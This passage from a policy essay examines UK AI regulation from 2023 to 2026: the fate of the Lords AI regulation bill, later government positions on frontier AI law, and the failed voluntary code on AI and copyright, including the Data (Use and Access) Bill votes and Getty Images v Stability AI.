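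The government's assessment of the risks was one-sided. It often said that an early law could be ineffective, burdensome or soon out of date, while its critics described the risks of delay. At third reading Holmes predicted that British businesses, wanting certainty, would follow the European Union's AI Act. Lord Browne of Ladyton had similarly argued in November that companies would obey foreign rules to trade abroad, and Britain would have none of its own. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, feared a catastrophe and called the delay "seriously misconceived and very dangerous".

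Legislation also takes time. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, four and a half years after the government published its first proposals for it. If an AI law took as long, ministers would have to start well before the evidence was complete. Waiting to learn more does little harm when a government can act quickly afterwards, but British governments can rarely do so.

### Third reading and the promises kept

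The Lords dispensed with the committee stage on 24 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, and gave the bill its third reading on 10 May. Camrose said the government did not support the bill. He said it was not ruling out a new law, but the non-statutory approach was still right for now. Holmes had already replied to this argument after second reading, saying "It is not right for today" (Holmes).

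Camrose used the occasion to report progress, and Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* allows a comparison with the promises made in February:

- The regulators had published their plans, and on 1 May the government had put them together on one web page.
- The advisory service for businesses had opened on 22 April, with up to £2 million of public money. In March he had told peers to expect it in mid-May.
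- The steering committee of regulators and officials, due in spring, was still at the design stage.
- He did not mention the register of AI risks. An official had told the Lords committee in November that the department was committed to publishing it about a year after the white paper. In March, when that year was up, Camrose had said only that a consultation on it would begin shortly.

Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, welcomed this list but feared that Britain was losing momentum and slipping back. He said Sunak had promised to lead the world, but the European Union had now set out its position. Camrose disagreed, pointing to the coming summit in Seoul and saying there was "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". The summit was a fair answer about diplomacy, but Empey had asked whether there would be a legislative framework, and Camrose said nothing new about that.

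The bill passed the Lords and went to the Commons, where MPs never debated it. Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the parliamentary session ended two days later, and the bill fell. His government left office on 5 July, before fulfilling the two most important promises in the white paper response, which were to consult experts on the most capable systems in the summer and to publish an update on developers' duties by the end of the year.

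### Labour's promise and the position in late 2026

At second reading Baroness Twycross said a Labour government would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI. At third reading Lord Leong said Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation". The party's manifesto repeated the pledge of binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 included the aim but no bill.

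Holmes argued for a law again in his February 2025 report, *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, and reintroduced his bill on 4 March, when it had its formal first reading. Westminster Brief shows no later stage, and the bill seems to have fallen when the session ended in spring 2026.

Later in 2025 Holmes asked when ministers would publish their promised consultation on an AI bill, and suggested September. Lord Vallance, whose review had helped shape the white paper and who was by then a Labour minister, replied that it would not be September and that he could not say more (Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*).

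Camrose, in opposition by then, told Rembold that his framework "is standing the test of time" and that Labour seemed to be "very much on the same page". He was right that Labour had not replaced it. But when he defended the framework in 2024, the plan was to add a duty on regulators and eventually binding requirements on the most advanced developers. Neither appears to have become law. The framework has lasted partly because two governments put off these later stages. DSIT, which housed its central function, has since been abolished.

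Pressure for a law grew during 2026. By September the government, now led by Andy Burnham, had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). In October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go. That month ministers also proposed adding a clause to a cyber security bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain powers over AI developers without a separate AI law.

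On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) includes no AI bill, and companies could still decline the AI Security Institute's offer to evaluate their models. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that international agreement would come before any dedicated law at home.

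Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. He worried that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, disagreed, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

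Camrose had said that the government knew too little to legislate. Reynolds argues that Britain has too little power over the companies, and more evidence will not answer that objection. In March 2024, Fairfax had similarly said that some people thought ministers were avoiding regulation to protect the institute's access to models. There may be a real risk that companies would withdraw, because most frontier developers are American and Britain is a small part of their market. But if companies can deter a law by threatening to withdraw, the voluntary arrangement gives them a veto over the legislation that was supposed to follow if the arrangement failed.

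## The failed code of practice on AI and copyright

Copyright was the one dispute that fell entirely within Camrose's brief. AI developers were copying books, articles, pictures and recordings to train their models, mostly without asking, and rights holders wanted them to stop or pay. The government tried for a voluntary agreement, as it had on the testing of models. Testing had cost the AI companies little, but a copyright code was likely to cost either them or the rights holders a lot of money.

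### What the law required

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner of a work the sole right to copy it, and storing a work on a computer counts as copying. A developer who assembles a training dataset in Britain therefore needs a licence for every protected work in it, unless an exception applies. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so anyone may use the facts in a newspaper article, but a developer normally has to copy the whole article to extract them.

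Lawyers call this kind of copying text and data mining, which means using computers to copy and analyse large amounts of material. It includes collecting data to train AI models. Parliament made a copyright exception for it in 2014, but only for non-commercial research, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains. The researcher must already have lawful access to the work. A university can analyse the journals it subscribes to, and the publisher cannot forbid this by contract, but the university needs permission to pass its copies to a company. A company that trains a model to sell it cannot use the exception.

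British copyright law applies to copying in Britain. If a developer copies a British novel onto servers in the United States, the novelist has to find out about the copying and then sue there, where developers argue that training is "fair use". Developers often train their models in the countries with the most flexible laws, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

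### From an exception to a code

In June 2022 the government proposed to extend the exception to cover mining for any purpose, including commercial training. Rights holders could still have charged for access to their works, but they could not have opted out or charged extra for mining. Musicians, publishers and a Lords committee objected strongly, and on 1 February 2023 George Freeman, Camrose's predecessor, told MPs that the government would not go ahead.

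Sir Patrick Vallance's review then recommended that ministers clarify how intellectual property law applied to generative AI. Vallance favoured letting developers mine available material and using copyright law to govern their models' output. On 15 March, six weeks after Freeman's announcement and eight days after Camrose's appointment, the government accepted the recommendation but chose to pursue it through a code of practice. The code was to make data mining licences easier to get and to protect rights holders, according to *The government’s code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023). A firm that signed up could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. If the talks failed, the government could consider legislation.

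The IPO invited the technology, creative and research sectors to form a working group, which first met on 5 June 2023. Its members included the BBC, the British Library, the Financial Times, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI. Getty Images, the picture agency, was already suing Stability in the High Court for training on its photographs, so Stability could hardly concede to the working group that training needed a licence while denying liability in court.

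The government had wanted the code by summer, then by autumn. On 14 November the Earl of Devon asked Camrose what ministers were doing to make technology companies seek rights holders' informed consent. Camrose said he had met the Creative Industries Council the day before, that progress was slow, and that the disagreements were over how to interpret the law in several jurisdictions (Parallel Parliament). He was still convinced there was a "landing zone" that everyone could accept. Two weeks later he told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he had hoped to have the code by the end of the year, but that both sides had asked him not to rush.

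### Why the two sides could not agree

Rights holders had a simple legal case that developers were copying whole works for commercial use and that no exception covered this. They also had a strong economic case, because a model trained on an illustrator's pictures can produce pictures that compete with the illustrator's, so the developer takes both the work and some of the future income from it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and former film director, later complained that creators were expected to "build AI for free with our work and then rent it back". Rights holders also did not think a right to opt out would help much, because an author cannot control every copy of a book or picture on the internet.

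Developers replied that models learn statistical patterns from works, and that nobody owns these patterns. A frontier model needs billions of items, many by people no company could trace, so a duty to negotiate over each one might amount to a ban. Developers could also point to the United States, the European Union and Japan, where training on public material without a negotiated licence is lawful, or at least arguably so, under certain conditions. If Britain were stricter, companies could train elsewhere and offer the same models to British customers, so Britain would lose the investment and its creators would be no better off.

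The developers' practical argument is better than their legal one. A finished model contains patterns, but that does not excuse the copying that produced it, at least if the copying took place in Britain. Rights holders, however, had no good answer to training abroad except to persuade Parliament to put conditions on models offered in Britain.

Each side judged a possible code by what it expected a court to decide. Rights holders believed the law already required a licence for AI training, so they would lose by accepting a code with easier terms. Developers believed they needed no licence, or could avoid needing one by training abroad, so a code that made them pay would leave them worse off. Neither side had much reason to compromise until somebody settled the legal question, and the government had chosen not to give its view.

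They also disagreed about disclosure. In the later consultation, creative businesses wanted the law to require developers to reveal their training sources. Technology companies said they also supported transparency, but wanted high-level, industry-led commitments. A novelist cannot tell from a general description of a dataset whether it includes her book.

### Camrose's answers to the committee

The fullest record of Camrose's position is the hearing of 28 November 2023, in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said anyone who creates "a work of the mind" should be able to expect a reasonable reward, and he did not believe successful AI depended on infringing copyright. But he wanted a voluntary agreement, because strict British rules might send developers to countries that Britain could not control. If no agreement was possible, the government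 would look at other means, perhaps including legislation, which he very much hoped to avoid.

Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked for the government's legal position. Camrose said it was difficult to give one for so many contexts. When Lord Foster of Bath pressed him, he gave the general rule that copying a protected work infringes copyright unless the copier has permission or an exception applies. He added that the answer could vary with the model, because copyright does not protect the information inside a work. Baroness Stowell then asked for a formal statement of how the government interpreted the law. He would not commit to this, fearing that a statement suited to one use might be wrong for another.

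Camrose had some reason for caution, since a minister's opinion does not bind a judge and Getty's case was pending. But the government could have given its view on only the most common dispute, over companies that copy whole works in Britain to train commercial models. Camrose's general rule nearly covered it. In May 2025 a Labour minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told peers that works are protected unless an existing exemption applies or the rights holder has given permission. A similar statement in 2023 would not have stopped anyone from training models abroad, but it would have given the working group a starting point.

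He was also inconsistent about whether the government was waiting for the courts. He told Foster that it was "waiting for the courts' interpretation". A few minutes later, after Baroness Featherstone warned that intellectual property owners could not wait that long, he told her he had not meant to suggest that the government was waiting for the outcome of any case.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected that people could have argued about any form of copyright infringement that it was international and that innovation would move overseas, yet in every other area "you need law that is black and white". She asked why large language models should be different. Camrose accepted the point in principle but replied that AI copies far more, far faster and more cheaply, and that a company can quite easily train its model in another jurisdiction.

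The speed and scale of the copying make the problem more urgent, but they are hardly a reason to prefer a voluntary code. The risk that companies will train their models abroad is a real objection to a strict law, but it is an even greater problem for a code, since a company willing to move its training to escape a law can ignore a code without moving. The best argument for the code was that it could offer easier licences to developers who joined, although a developer who thinks it needs no licence will not pay much for an easier one.

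Camrose was less clear about transparency. Healy asked whether he would support requirements letting rights holders check whether a dataset contained their works, perhaps through an independent auditor, and he said he would "certainly consider" it. When Foster suggested insisting on openness about training data, Camrose preferred to test voluntary standards first. Two weeks earlier, Lord Holmes had asked whether developers should have to publish the data and intellectual property they trained on. Camrose did not answer that question and instead praised companies for publishing their safety policies.

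### The talks collapse

On 2 February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models. The committee thought it was unfair for technology firms to profit from rights holders' work without permission or payment. It asked the government to publish its view on whether the law protected rights holders well enough. It also asked the government to prepare to settle the dispute, by legislation if necessary, if the IPO talks had not succeeded by the spring.

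They had already failed, and four days later the government confirmed in its white paper response that the working group would be unable to agree an effective code. Ministers from DSIT and the culture department would hold talks with both sectors themselves. They would explore ways for rights holders to learn whether developers had used their work, and would "soon" set out further proposals. The government made no move towards the legislation it had mentioned in June 2023 as a possible next step.

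In April the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee criticised the lack of a settlement, which it said favoured AI developers because they could carry on using works while creators had no practical remedy. It asked ministers to set measurable objectives for the new talks. In late May the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a licensing framework and said it expected developers would have to pay for past infringements. By then Sunak had called the election. When Camrose left office, the government had not produced a code, published proposals on transparency or issued a statement of the law.

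The culture committee was right that delay was not neutral. Developers trained new generations of models while ministers sought a compromise, and a later licence for future use would not by itself compensate anyone for that training. The government might have failed to find a compromise whatever it did, but it could have set a firm end date for the talks and said what it would do next.

### Labour's attempt and Camrose in opposition

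Labour opened a consultation on 17 December 2024. It offered four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that let rights holders opt out, with new transparency rules. Ministers preferred the opt-out. Creative businesses thought it unworkable, while some in the AI and research sectors thought it stricter than the rules abroad. Most of the 11,520 responses opposed it. Many were based on template letters from campaigners, so the total partly reflects how well the creative industries had organised.

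Kidron meanwhile used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill on other matters, to press for transparency. She argued that copyright law needed no change, but that nobody could enforce it without knowing what developers had copied. She won five votes in the Lords in 2025. The figures come from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) and its companion pages, and Camrose's views come mostly from Parallel Parliament's *36 Viscount Camrose debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*.

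| Date | What Kidron proposed | Lords vote | Camrose's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | The first of several amendments on copyright and its enforcement | 145 to 126 | He had concerns about the drafting, and his side proposed a digital watermark. |
| 12 May | Regulations on transparency about the data that AI developers use | 272 to 125 | He supported her, and said a week later that his side had voted with her. |
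| 19 May | A revised version, specifically about copyright works | 289 to 118 | He praised her case but said the government would get its bill. |
| 2 June | A ministerial statement on infringement and a draft bill | 242 to 116 | He urged ministers to accept, but would not join a prolonged dispute. |
| 4 June | The same again | 221 to 116 | He called the government's handling "reprehensible". |

After the first of the May votes, Camrose argued that an opposition had to respect the elected House's decision, which kept removing Kidron's amendments. This suggests he abstained from then on, but 83 other Conservatives voted with her on 4 June, according to UK Parliament. Harding, who had challenged him in 2023, praised Kidron on 11 June for achieving rare unanimity across the House (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). Camrose's restraint did not cause Kidron to lose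 any of these votes, and the government had enough votes in the Commons to remove her amendments regardless.

Camrose himself proposed a digital watermark to identify licensed content, and he wanted the government to report on the use of British works by AI companies overseas. A watermark could help honest developers see which works they may use, but authors could not use it to find out whether a developer had ignored the mark, and it would not help with works that developers had already copied. In 2023 he had been uncomfortable with relying wholly on technology.

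On 19 May he told Baroness Jones that the government's process was too long and agreed with Harding that "perfect is the enemy of good". On 4 June he said that uncertainty about AI and copyright was damaging (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). Both criticisms were fair, but they also applied to the government he had served. Jones had promised reports within twelve months, while his own government had spent eleven months on a code and five more without publishing an alternative. He had moved from treating law as a last resort to backing a legal duty of transparency, though he was again speaking as a front-bench spokesman.

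Jones opposed Kidron's transparency duty, arguing that transparency, licensing and enforcement should be dealt with together and that regulating one first would restrict the choices on the others. She also pointed out that the duty would not take effect for eighteen months. The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became law without the duty. The Act required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but did not change what developers may copy.

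### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court ruled on 4 November 2025 in the case that Camrose had mentioned to the committee. It did not decide whether training in Britain needs a licence, because Getty had dropped that claim during the trial. Getty lacked evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the United Kingdom.

Getty relied instead on the rules against importing infringing copies. It argued that Stability broke the law by bringing the model into Britain, because the model was an "article" and making it there would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an article could be intangible, such as a computer file. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won only a narrow claim that some images from early versions bore its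 trade marks.

The ruling supported Camrose's fear about training abroad. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer can copy works overseas and offer the finished model in Britain without infringing UK copyright, provided the model does not store the works. The ruling also showed the weakness of waiting for the courts, because judges decide only the claims before them, and the claim that mattered most to the working group was no longer part of the case. In November 2026 Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

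### The position in 2026

On 18 March 2026 the government abandoned its preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said it "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported. The government said it would gather more evidence and not change the law until it was confident that reform would work. It also planned to develop best practice on transparency with industry, and not to intervene in the growing licensing market for now.

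This leaves the existing law in place. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* says the government had originally judged that this law failed to deliver control, transparency or access. There is a reasonable argument for waiting while companies strike deals and foreign courts decide cases, but an individual illustrator usually cannot afford to negotiate or sue as large publishers can, and voluntary best practice will help her only if developers follow it. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called for compulsory disclosure of training data, and the government replied in August that it was still considering whether such a duty would be workable.

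It has also become harder to tell who in government is responsible for AI and copyright. Camrose was minister for both AI and intellectual property, but the announcement of Narayan's appointment as AI minister in July 2026 did not mention intellectual property (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). Narayan works from the Cabinet Office, while the reply to the petition came from the business department. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask who was in charge of AI and copyright. In the same letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online.
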